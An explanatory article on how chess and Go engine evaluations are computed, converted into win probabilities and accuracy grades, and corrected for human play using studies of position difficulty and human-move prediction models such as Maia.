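# Turning Superhuman Game-Engine Judgments into Advice People Can Use

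## What an engine reports and what a player needs to know

A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations of a game and recommends moves. In 1997 IBM's engine Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match. Today the free engine Stockfish 18 plays better than any human, even on old hardware. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) points out that the organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship retired the event in 2024 on the grounds that building stronger engines no longer had research value.

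Players use engines to review their games, but an engine returns a number and a list of moves. Turning these into advice a person can use takes several steps: interpreting the number, allowing for human error, finding the reason behind a move, putting that reason into words, checking the explanation, and testing whether the reader then plays better.

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. Under the standard formula, the stronger player can expect a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, where d is the gap and a draw counts as half a point. A gap of 100 gives the stronger player about 64% of the points, and a gap of 400 gives about 91%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the human range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, with some variation between rating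 systems. Some lists have placed Stockfish above 4000. Its developers consider it almost impossible to establish its rating on the human scale, because a person would have to keep playing it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

### How an engine reaches a judgment

The Stockfish FAQ explains the basic procedure, called minimax, on a scale small enough to work through by hand. The program goes through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on down to some limit. It gives each position at the limit a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. It then works backwards, keeping the highest number wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is. The number it obtains for the starting position is that position's score. The sequence of best moves for both sides that leads to this score is the main line,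 or principal variation.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each side, means examining nearly three quadrillion sequences. At Stockfish's top speed of a little over 500 million positions a second, that would take about two months.

Engines therefore leave most of the tree unexplored. Alpha-beta search safely cuts some of it: once a single reply shows that a move is worse than an option already found, the program can drop the move without examining the other replies. Much of the other cutting relies on educated guesses. The program skips moves that look poor or searches them only shallowly, and it follows forcing moves such as checks beyond the nominal depth limit. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply on average. The developers acknowledge that this selective search sometimes overlooks a short checkmate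 that a plain search would have found earlier.

The numbers at the ends of the branches used to come from human knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the Stockfish of 2016, which added up features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. The sum was reliable only for quiet positions, so the program first played out any pending captures. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that takes basic facts about the board and returns a value (*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). The network runs very fast on an ordinary processor and improved the engine's play. But teachers lost a way to explain evaluations, because anyone could split the old sum into its parts and see that king safety, say, accounted for most of it, while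 the network's output has no such parts.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, relies on a larger network and a much more selective search. The network has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability, which is in effect an estimate of how promising the move is. The value is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both outputs and makes many separate trips into the tree of continuations. On each trip the program favours moves that have a high policy probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom tried. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the value enters the averages of all the moves on the path. After the search, the program generally plays the move it has visited most.

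AlphaZero learned both outputs by playing against itself, starting with random weights. Training moved the value v towards the result z of each game, and the policy p towards π, the share of visits that the search had given each move. It did this by minimising (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues note in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that the move with the highest policy probability is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays after searching.

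Silver and colleagues reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero's design. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's policy guides which moves the search explores, and its value predicts the outcome from each position the search reaches. Monroe and colleagues gave Leela a new network that added over 100 Elo points. Versions with such networks beat Stockfish in several online tournaments, although Stockfish is still generally considered the strongest engine. They also tested the network without search, taking the move with the highest policy probability, and it solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Because there was no search, those solutions have no tree of variations that a player could inspect.

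The two families have since grown closer. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions rescored with a Leela network.

### What appears on the screen

A player reviewing a game sees very little of the engine's workings. ChessTempo's *Engine Lines Display*, a help page from a chess training site, describes a screen where each row shows the search depth, the score, a move, and the best line after that move. The top row is the engine's first choice, and the rows below it are alternatives. Scores appear in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage of one pawn. Engines count in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, while Go programs typically give a win rate. The score applies to the position at the end of the line, so a player looking for the extra pawn may not find it on the board until several moves later.

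It is easy to read too much into an engine's search depth. The Chess.com tutorial *How To Use A Chess Engine* explains a depth of 20 as looking 20 half-moves, or plies, ahead, ten for each side. This is correct as a measure of length, but because the engine prunes so much, a depth of 20 does not mean it has checked every possible line within those 20 plies.

In gatoruss's TalkChess forum thread *Interpeting Chess Engine Analysis*, Erhard Henkes posted Stockfish's analysis of a position from a common opening, after three moves by each side. Stockfish searched 696 million positions in seven and a half minutes and reached depth 39. It ranked castling first, with a score of 23 centipawns and estimated chances of 1.9% for a win, 98.0% for a draw and 0.1% for a loss. The second choice had a provisional score of 14 centipawns and a 98.6% chance of a draw. Counting draws as half, the two moves differ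 by about 0.4 of a percentage point in expected result, but a learner who sees scores of 23 and 14 could easily conclude that the second move is a mistake.

Words such as "blunder" or "brilliant" are not part of the engine's output. Websites add them, using rules of their own.

### From a correct judgment to a usable one

Even a position with three pieces shows what an engine's output leaves out. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on b4. Black has only a king, on c8, and it is Black's turn. (Letters name the columns from White's left to right, and numbers count the rows from White's side.) White wins if the pawn reaches the eighth row and becomes a queen, and the game is a draw if Black can prevent that. Svetozar Gligorić and Bobby Fischer reached this position in 1959, with Fischer playing Black.

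Black has five legal moves. Moving the king sideways to b8 draws, and the other four lose. Because best play leads to a draw, an engine scores the position at 0.00 or very close to it. Its main line might be Black king to b8, White king to c5, Black king to c7.

**The score assumes engine-level play afterwards.** Zero is right for a player who will find the sidestep to b8 and then keep finding the only good move. Black's king must go to c7 if White's king goes to c5, and to b7 if it goes to b5. A beginner who picks at random has a one in five chance of getting the first move right, and one who thinks the king should hurry towards the pawn has no chance, because every step forward loses. For a beginner, "equal" describes the position poorly. It also misleads White, who might agree to a draw against an opponent likely to go wrong.

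Stockfish's scale has this assumption built in. Its developers fitted the link between score and result to games Stockfish played against itself, and they warn that a player with a negative score can still beat a weak opponent. Even in a grandmaster's games, results can differ from what correct play would give. King, rook and bishop against king and rook is generally a draw with correct defence, yet the English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it 27 times out of 27.

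**The main line gives moves without reasons.** In the Fischer position, the best move takes the king sideways, no nearer to the pawn, and the screen doesn't show why. If White's king reaches a6, b6 or c6, the pawn gets through whatever Black does. Black can guard those squares by taking the opposition, which means placing the black king directly opposite White's, with one empty square between them and White to move. Kings may not stand next to each other, so White must give way. From b8, Black can take the opposition whether White comes to b5 or c5. If Black steps forward to b7 or c7 at once, White takes it first.

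Running the engine longer would produce more moves but still no mention of the three squares. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call engines "silent experts" for this reason. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand said in a recent interview, quoted by Cui and colleagues, that people can still disagree with an engine but have "lost the ability to explain why". When the idea is encoded in a neural network, researchers need separate methods to extract it from the activations.

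**A judgment about one position does not give a player the move for the next.** Suppose Black has memorised the main line, and White moves the king to b5 instead of c5. Black replies with the memorised c7, White goes to a6, and the game is lost. Cui and colleagues define a complete strategy as a rule that gives a move for every position in which it is the player's turn. An engine in effect supplies one, because the user can consult it after every move, but a player cannot consult it during a game.

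In the next game the pawn will be somewhere else, and "king to b8" will be worth nothing. The lesson that carries over is to use the opposition to keep the enemy king off the squares two rows in front of the pawn. This holds only if the pawn has not crossed the middle of the board and is not on an edge column. The shorter rule, "always take the opposition", is wrong, because the endgame authority Yuri Averbakh gave a position in which taking it only draws, while walking straight to one of the critical squares wins.

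Usable advice improves a person's later decisions when the engine is absent. "King to b8, 0.00" is true, and following it saves this game for Black, but it fails this standard because it leaves Black no better prepared for another game. "Black calmly regroups and keeps a solid position" reads well but also fails, because it doesn't tell the player which square to choose. Whether advice meets the standard also depends on the person. A grandmaster has known about the opposition since childhood and gains nothing from hearing the rule, however accurate and well put it is.

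The way researchers grade explanations determines which of these qualities they measure. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. They assessed its playing strength and its success at puzzles, and had another language model rate its prose. These are reasonable checks on the source of the advice, since an explanation of a bad move is of little use, but none of them measures how a reader plays afterward. Cui and colleagues come closer by giving a player a written description of the engine's strategy for a puzzle and letting the player move. Stockfish then scores the final position, and they compare the result with what the same player achieves without the description. A description that sounds plausible but omits the decisive detail earns little credit. However, the player has the description at hand while playing the puzzle it describes. A further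 test, with new positions and no description, would be needed to show whether the player learned anything that applies elsewhere.

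## Converting a score into a chance of winning

Lichess, a free chess website, uses a single formula to turn an engine's score in centipawns (cp) into a percentage:

win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·cp))

| Score in centipawns | Win probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| +100 | 59% |
| +300 | 75% |
| +800 | 95% |
| +900 | 96.5% |

A move that takes a player from +100 to 0 lowers their chance of winning by 9 percentage points, while one that takes them from +900 to +800 lowers it by only 1.5, although the engine's score falls by 100 centipawns in both cases. The slope of the curve is 0.00368·p·(1 − p), where p is the win probability, so a centipawn matters most at 50% and less as the result becomes certain. Lichess adopted the formula for this reason. Losing 300 centipawns is a serious blunder in a level position, where it lowers the chance of winning by 25 points, but going from +1500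 to +1200 lowers it by less than one.

The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula for rating gaps. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo use this similarity to justify the old custom of giving odds, in which the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece to make the game even. On Lichess's curve, an advantage of 100 centipawns is equivalent to a rating lead of about 64 points.

The formula's output, loosely called "win probability", makes more sense as an expected result, with a draw counting as half a win. At a score of 0 the formula gives each side 50%, which would leave no chance of a draw if these were literally the chances of winning.

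### Whose games the formula describes

Lichess fitted its curve to games between players rated 2300 on the site, who are far stronger than most of its users. Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* adds that these were rapid games, and that any such curve holds only for one pool of players and one time control. Grandmasters with hours to think turn an advantage of 1.5 pawns into a win much more often than club players do in blitz. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a Lichess blog post, proposes a separate curve for grandmasters because the standard one underestimates their chances. The standard curve presumably overestimates beginners' chances, since they are more likely to lose an advantage once they have it.

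This affects research as well as game review. Cui and colleagues used the Lichess formula to grade the positions that people and language models reached with the help of written strategies. Their percentages therefore estimate how well a 2300-rated player would do from those positions, regardless of who played the moves. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, fitted a new model instead, because neither Lichess's formula nor Stockfish's accounts for the players' ratings.

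Stockfish's developers fit their conversion to games the engine plays against itself. Until 2022 the score was nominally measured in pawns, but it no longer corresponded to the material on the board once a neural network took over the evaluation. VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, listed the score at which Stockfish won half of its games against itself as 113 centipawns in June 2020, 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022. A player who updated the engine could therefore see a much higher score for a position whose winning chances had not changed.

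Since version 15.1, released in late 2022, Stockfish has defined +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Almost all the other games are draws, so the expected result is about 75%. Lichess's formula gives 59% for the same score and reaches 75% only at about +3.00. In the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a Lichess user asked which curve was still valid. Both curves can be valid, because an engine that is one "pawn" ahead wastes the advantage less often than a person does.

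Keeping a score of +1.00 equal to a 50% chance of winning requires regular refitting. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, updated the model on 1 September 2026 with 109 million positions from about two million games. An old score of 78 centipawns now appears as roughly 100. The update changes the displayed scores but not how the engine plays. Anyone comparing analyses from before and after it needs to know which version produced each score.

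### Wins, draws and losses

An expected result of 50% can describe either a dead draw or a wild position that each side wins half the time. A player who needs a win should avoid the dead draw and might welcome the wild position, but can't distinguish them from the percentage alone.

AlphaZero's value output counts a draw as half a win, so it cannot distinguish a certain draw from equal chances of winning and losing. Leela Chess Zero's developers removed this limitation by having the engine predict wins, draws and losses separately, as all of its networks have done since July 2019, according to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). Most chess programs at the time were still designed for a score in pawns and could not display the three predictions.

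Stockfish calculates the three shares from its score after the search. If v is the engine's internal value for a position, the model is:

- win = 1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))
- loss = 1 / (1 + e^((a + v)/b))
- draw = 1 − win − loss

Here a is the internal value at which the engine wins half its games, and b sets how gradually the chance of winning changes around that point. The displayed score, in centipawns, is 100·v/a.

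Both a and b depend on how much material remains. The model counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so both sides' full sets total 78. An advantage is harder to convert when few pieces are left, partly because the defender can often give up a piece for the last pawn and leave the attacker with too little to force checkmate. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533*, noted that a score of +1 is more likely to win early in the middlegame than late in the endgame. That version of the model used the move number, and the current one uses material. With Nurnberg's parameters, an internal value of 304 gives a 57% chance of winning when all the pieces are on the board and 35% when the count is 17.

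Stockfish allows for some of this difference before it displays a score. It would show those two positions as +1.07 and +0.88. But the adjustment makes the chances agree only at +1.00, as Nurnberg's parameters show for other scores:

| Score on screen | Win and draw, all pieces on the board | Win and draw, material count of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 2% and 96% | 0.4% and 99% |
| +0.50 | 12% and 88% | 6% and 94% |
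| +1.00 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| +1.50 | 88% and 12% | 94% and 6% |

When the engine is half a pawn ahead, it is twice as likely to win with a full board as in a late endgame, though a draw is by far the most likely result in both. As its score rises from +0.50 to +1.50, a probable draw becomes a probable win. Lichess's curve rises only about 9 percentage points over the same range. Human games are drawn far less often than these engine games. Users can see the engine's chances of a win, draw and loss by turning on its UCI_ShowWDL option, if their chess program supports it.

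### Accuracy percentages and move labels

Review sites turn changes in win probability into grades. The score before a move already assumes the best move available. As Lichess explains, a player can then only keep the winning chances or reduce them, and even a brilliant move gains nothing. Its grade for a single move depends on the drop d, in percentage points:

accuracy = 103.17·e^(−0.0435·d) − 3.17

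A move that doesn't lower the player's chance of winning gets 100% accuracy. Losing 100 centipawns from a level position gets about 66%, and losing the same amount from +900 gets about 94%. Accuracy also depends on the engine's scale. If Lichess adopted Stockfish's September 2026 scale but kept its own formulas, a mistake from a level position that used to count as a loss of 78 centipawns would count as a loss of 100, and its accuracy would fall from 72% to 66%.

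Lichess calculates the accuracy of a whole game by averaging the accuracy of its moves in two ways. The first is a weighted average. Lichess divides the game into overlapping windows, measures how much the win probability swings within each, and gives more weight to moves in windows with larger swings. The second is the harmonic mean of all the moves, which a single very bad move lowers sharply. Nine moves at 100% and one at 10% have an ordinary average of 91% but a harmonic mean of 53%. The final figure is halfway between the weighted average and the harmonic mean. Lichess says it tuned this method to match what players expect accuracy to feel like.

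Chess.com, the largest chess site, also adjusted its scale to suit its users. According to its help page *How is accuracy in Analysis determined?*, the first version spread human play across the whole range from 0 to 100. Someone who found the engine's best move 40% of the time could get a score in single digits, while a very good but imperfect game often received 99.9. Low scores upset people, and high ones led to accusations of cheating. The current version is modeled on school test scores, with most games scoring between 50 and 95.

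An accuracy score is a poor measure of skill. Lichess warns that a player whose opponent blunders early can score very highly without playing especially well, because most moves in a won position barely lower the chance of winning. Weaker players are often reluctant to resign, which leads to long, one-sided endings that raise scores further. Strong players set each other harder problems, which can lower their scores. Lichess and Chess.com also use different formulas and search depths, so they can give different percentages for the same game.

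Labels such as "blunder" come from dividing the same scale into bands. A user's post in the Chess.com forum thread *Move Evaluation Descriptions* reproduces the site's limits for these bands in expected points, which count a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. World Chess, another playing site, uses the same limits but names the bands differently.

| Expected points lost | Chess.com | World Chess |
|---|---|---|
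| None | Best | Excellent |
| Up to 0.02 | Excellent | Great |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Good | Nice |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Inaccuracy | Inaccuracy |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Mistake | Mistake |
| 0.20 or more | Blunder | Huge blunder |

World Chess calls the best available move "excellent", while Chess.com uses the word for a move slightly worse than the best. On Lichess's curve, a player's chance of winning falls by 0.20 after a loss of about 230 centipawns from a level position, or about 500 from +800. Chess.com uses its own conversion, and variable655 reports in *How to calculate the percentage of winning using the evaluation bar?* that this conversion includes the players' ratings. If so, the same move in the same position can be a blunder for one player and a mistake for another.

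Sharp cutoffs also give small differences too much importance. A loss of 0.09 counts as an inaccuracy and a loss of 0.11 as a mistake, yet a slightly longer search could easily move a score that far. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can tell good chess moves from bad ones, uses only clearly good and clearly bad moves. It leaves out the moves in between, treating the engine's labels for those as unreliable. A player reviewing a game could sensibly leave them out too.

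### Win rate and score lead in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. White receives a few points to compensate for moving second, normally including a half point that rules out draws. A win counts the same whatever the margin.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, reports a win rate and a score lead. The win rate is its estimate of a player's chance of winning. The score lead is its estimate of how many points ahead the player is, or roughly how many points the player could give away and still have an even game. Chess has no comparable margin because its games don't end with a points total.

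Win rate depends on the lead and also on how much of the game is still undecided. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the final margin varies around the current lead in a bell curve. Near the end of a close game little remains to be settled, so let the typical variation be one point. A player who leads by one point then has a win rate of 84%. A careless move that gives up two points reduces it to 16%, a fall of 68 percentage points for an error that would hardly register in the opening. Now take a player who leads by 30 points in the middle of the game, with a typical variation of 10. Giving up 10 points lowers the win rate from 99.9% to 97.7%. This error is five times as large in points but costs about a thirtieth as much win rate. (The numbers are illustrative, and KataGo learns its estimates from games against itself.)

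Someone who reviews Go games by win rate alone will therefore spend time on tiny endgame slips in close games and overlook large misjudgments in games that were already decided. The score lead corrects this because it measures both errors in points. But it can make good play look like a mistake, since a player who is far ahead may deliberately give up a few points to remove the last danger. It helps to read the two numbers together, using the lead to see how large a loss was and the win rate to see whether it endangered the result.

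Chess players who switch from centipawns to win probability face the same trade-off. The conversion correctly shows that a slip at +900 seldom changes the result, but it hides poor technique that might matter in a closer game.

### When the score itself is wrong

No conversion can correct a score that is wrong. The best-known examples in chess are fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break despite having much more material. In a simple example, White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a bishop that moves on dark squares, while Black has only a king, in the corner at a8. White is ahead by the equivalent of about four pawns. But the pawn can become a queen only on a8, which is a light square, so the bishop can never drive Black's king away from it, and the game is a draw.

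Engines handle this example well. They can also consult tablebases, which are databases of the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including kings and pawns. (Stockfish shows a tablebase win as a score near 200.00, which is not a count of pawns. A score of 199.50 means a won tablebase position is 50 plies away.) Fortresses with more pieces can still mislead an engine. Every line it searches ends with the stronger side far ahead in material, and nothing in those lines forces a draw. The game would end under the rule against playing fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that point may be too far ahead for the search to reach. The screen can then show +3.00, an almost certain win on Stockfish's scale, in a position that nobody can win. A typical warning sign is a high score that stays the same however many moves the players make.

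A score of 0.00 can be correct and still distort the grading of moves. It often means that both sides must repeat moves, because whoever deviates comes out worse. Regan's *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016) examined games between evenly matched players and counted as a blunder any move that lowered the engine's score by 1.50 or more. Players rated 2600 and above made six times as many blunders when slightly behind as when slightly ahead. Regan doubted that psychology could explain such a sudden change at zero and suspected that the engines caused it. Under this hypothesis, when a player who is slightly ahead makes a bad move, the position often leads to one of these repetitions, so the engine records only a small loss. When a player at zero or below makes the same kind of mistake, the engine records the full loss. If Regan is right, accuracy scores and move labels based on these numbers are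 too harsh on the side that is slightly worse. The hypothesis could be tested in games that forbid repetition, where there should be no such jump.

Go engines have a more serious fault. A group of connected stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. When a group forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones, KataGo can rate it as safe even though the opponent is about to capture it. KataGo's estimated win rate then stays close to 100% until the loss is nearly unavoidable. Researchers discovered the weakness in 2022 by training a program to beat KataGo, and human players have since used the same method without a computer's help during the game. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which made the original attack less effective. But in tests published in 2024, newly trained attack programs still beat the strengthened versions.

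## Correcting the score for human play

On average, a score of 0.00 predicts human results well. *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, a Lichess blog post by plentifulnoodles, compared engine scores with the results of three-minute games, using samples of 1,000 games between players of similar rating. In level positions, weak and strong players scored about the same. Ratings mattered once one side was clearly ahead, because stronger players more often convert winning positions and save losing ones.

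But an average could hide large differences between positions. If half of all level positions favoured White by ten percentage points and the other half favoured Black by ten, each side would still score 50% overall. Someone deciding whether to enter a particular position needs to know how players score in that position.

### Level scores, uneven results

Park tested this one position at a time, using 26.4 million Lichess games from October 2025 between players rated at least 1000. The candidates were positions from the first 20 moves that occurred at least 1,000 times in the first half of the month. Stockfish 18 analysed 7,465 of them to increasing depths. Park kept the 1,661 whose final score was within 10 centipawns of zero and had stayed fairly steady as the search deepened. These positions occurred 16.1 million times in all.

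White may score well from a position because the stronger player usually has White there. Park therefore fitted a model that predicts White's result from the rating gap, the general level of the ratings and the time control. For equally rated blitz players, it predicts a score of 51.5% for White, since moving first is a slight advantage. A position's skew is the average difference between its actual results and these predictions. If the model predicts 52% for White and White scores 55%, the skew is three percentage points.

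To test whether the skews were more than luck, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same group. This discarded half the data, but no account could then influence both measurements. Park measured every skew once in each group and calculated a replication slope, which measures how much of a difference in skew in the first group reappears in the second. Pure chance would give a slope of about 0, and skews that carried over in full would give 1. Because some whole openings suit one side, Park compared each position only with others from the same opening family.

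The slope was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.74. Park shuffled the second group's skews within each family 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced a slope that high. Measurement noise seems to explain why the slope fell short of 1, because the slope rose to 0.94 among the 150 most popular positions, where the skews are measured more precisely. Skews from October also predicted those of June 2026, with a slope of 0.90, and with a slope of 1.01 in games between accounts absent from the October data.

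The effect is small but repeatable. A typical skew is about two percentage points, or roughly 20 centipawns on Lichess's curve. The skew favoured White in both groups in 566 positions and Black in both groups in 671. It changed direction in the other 424, as expected when many skews are close to zero. Only 71 positions had a skew of at least five percentage points towards the same side in both groups. Five percentage points is about the advantage of a 50-point rating lead, and Chess.com would class a move that lost that much as an inaccuracy. Some of these positions come from sharp openings such as the Englund Gambit, but Park also found skews of 8 to 11 percentage points in quiet ones, including a line of the Caro-Kann Defence. Within opening families, the engine's small remaining preferences explained only 2% of the variation in skew.

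Players on the disfavoured side also think longer. In the 71 positions with large skews, they averaged 4.2 seconds on their move after adjustment for time control and move number, compared with 2.5 seconds for players on the favoured side and 3.2 seconds in similar positions with little skew. Most of the difference remained when Park compared each player with their own usual pace, so it is not mainly due to slow players.

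None of this proves that the positions are harder for one side, because players choose their openings. Someone who has studied a trap at home will enter the line on purpose and reply from memory, while the opponent has to work out the moves at the board. Preparation could produce both the better results and the time gap, and it would explain why the favoured side moves faster than players do in neutral positions. Comparing positions within a family removes the effect of preferring a whole opening, but not of preferring a particular line within it. Park has planned a further study that randomly assigns players to both sides of a position. Until the results are available, a player who adopts a line because "Black scores well here" can't be sure of getting the same benefit without the same preparation.

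### Measures of difficulty

Park's method needs hundreds or thousands of games from the same position. Most positions in the middle of a game have never occurred before, so correcting their scores requires another way to estimate difficulty.

An early attempt, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016), used endgames with at most six pieces because tablebases give their exact results, which makes mistakes unambiguous. It covered 24.6 million decisions from three-minute online games and 880,000 from top-level tournaments. A blunder was any move that worsened the result under best play, such as turning a win into a draw. The paper defined a position's blunder potential, β, as the share of its legal moves that are blunders. In the Fischer endgame, where four of Black's five legal moves lose, β is 0.8.

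A simple model fitted the results well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)·β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the online players and 100 for the tournament players. At a blunder potential of 0.8, the model predicts that the online players will blunder 21% of the time and the tournament players 4%.

Errors depended more on the position than on the player's skill. Among the online players, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the rating by 600 points. Players rated 2700 made errors more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Features of the position gave 75% accuracy, the players' ratings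 55% and the time left on the clock 53%. The researchers also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. As in Park's study, players who spent more time on a move were more likely to get it wrong.

For positions with too many pieces for a tablebase, Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposed a measure based on the engine's main line. At each ply, Δ is the difference in centipawns between the best move and the second best, and Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference the player can detect. The chance of picking the better of the two moves is

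p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

The entropy of a line of n plies adds up the difficulty of its choices:

S = −log₂(p₁·p₂·…·pₙ) = Σ log₂(1 + e^(−Δᵢ/Δ₀))

An obvious move adds almost nothing to S, while a choice between two equally likely moves adds one bit. The chance of following the whole line is 2^(−S), so at four bits it is one in 16. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. When the best move is better by 50 centipawns, the formula gives a beginner a 62% chance of choosing it and an expert more than 99%.

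Barthelemy applied the formula to lines of eight plies, using about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. With the beginner's threshold, the average entropy was between six and seven bits out of a possible eight. With the expert's threshold, it was often below four, and the difficult lines were concentrated in positions scored within a pawn of equality, which made up 64% of the total. For beginners and intermediate players, difficult lines were common at almost any score. Barthelemy concluded that engine scores have limited practical value for most people, since they depend on moves that most people won't find. However, all the games were between elite players, so the "beginner" results are only what the formula predicts with a different threshold.

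*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) used the same formula to compare the two sides' difficulties in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements. Over each side's first ten moves, the difference in difficulty ranged from 4.5 bits more for White to 4.2 bits more for Black. This difference correlated only weakly with the engine's score (about 0.15), so a level score is a poor guide to which side has the harder decisions. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary online games, players thought longer when the measured difficulty was higher.

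But the formula is seriously flawed as a guide to danger because it treats a much better move as an obvious one. Suppose an engine scores the four losing moves in the Fischer endgame at −5.00 and the drawing move, the sidestep to b8, at 0.00. With that gap of 500 centipawns, the formula gives a beginner a 99% chance of finding the draw, but a beginner who knows nothing about the opposition may well miss it. The formula also counts a choice between two equally good moves as a full bit of difficulty, although neither move does any harm.

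Park's results are consistent with this. The 71 positions with large skews tended to have lower entropy than others from the same openings, on a related measure that covers the engine's top four moves. In these positions, one move tended to stand out as best, and the engine's score tended to change more as the search deepened. The difference was modest, but it suggests that results become lopsided when one side must find a particular move. Having many reasonable options may take up a player's time without worsening their results.

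Another approach is to measure difficulty from players' results. Training sites do this for puzzles by giving each one a rating, which rises when players fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) presents a network trained to estimate such ratings. But a puzzle rating measures only overall difficulty, and correcting a score also requires knowing which wrong moves people are likely to choose.

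### Predicting human moves

Weakening an engine until it plays at the right level is not enough to correct the score for human play, because engines and people of the same rating fail in different ways. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine set to a rating of 1500 with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. From equally good positions, the people scored about 0.08 points per game less than the engine, which the paper attributes to calculation errors and time pressure.

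Human-move models learn from human games. During training, the network takes a position from one of these games and gives every legal move a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the move the person played, training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p. AlphaZero's policy is trained in a similar way, but its target is the result of a search for good moves. A human-move model's target is the move the person played, so if most players at some level fall for a trap, the model learns to give that mistake a high probability.

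Maia, released in 2020, is a set of networks, each trained on games by players in one rating band. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network that takes the position and both players' ratings as input, so a user can keep the position fixed, change a rating and see how the predicted move changes. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

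Allie, the model presented in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts the next move from all the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. It also predicts how long the player will think. It can run a Monte Carlo tree search guided by its own policy and value estimates, which are learned from human games, and it searches more when it predicts a longer thinking time.

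Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that every skill level counted equally. The network sees the current position and the seven before it. It represents each player's rating as a mixture of two learned sets of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000, so a player rated 1500 is 70% the first and 30% the second. Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games:

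| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

A prediction counts as correct if the model's most probable move is the one the person played. No model could reach 100%, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

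The test left out the opening moves and everything after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. Maia-3's training also left out moves made under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) used a similar network but gave it the time control, both players' clocks and the time spent on recent moves. In November 2026 it reported an accuracy of 57.9%, against 57.5% for Maia-3, on new games filtered in the same way. With no filtering, the figures were 56.8% and 55.5%. The gap was almost five percentage points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. *Otter* (2026) describes another model that uses the clock and earlier moves, and reports an accuracy of 55.2% against a published 53.3% for Maia-2.

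At the other end of the rating scale, Maia-3 has trouble predicting the moves of players who calculate better than almost everyone in its training data. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, scored them with Stockfish, and trained a small network to adjust the probabilities. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players rated above 3000.

The correction needs a model whose probabilities match how often people play each move. If the model gives a move a probability of 30%, people should play it about 30% of the time. Accuracy doesn't test this because it only counts correct first guesses. *Maia-2* (2024) also found that models predict bad moves less well than good ones, partly because mistakes are more random. That is a problem for the correction, which depends on how often people make those mistakes.

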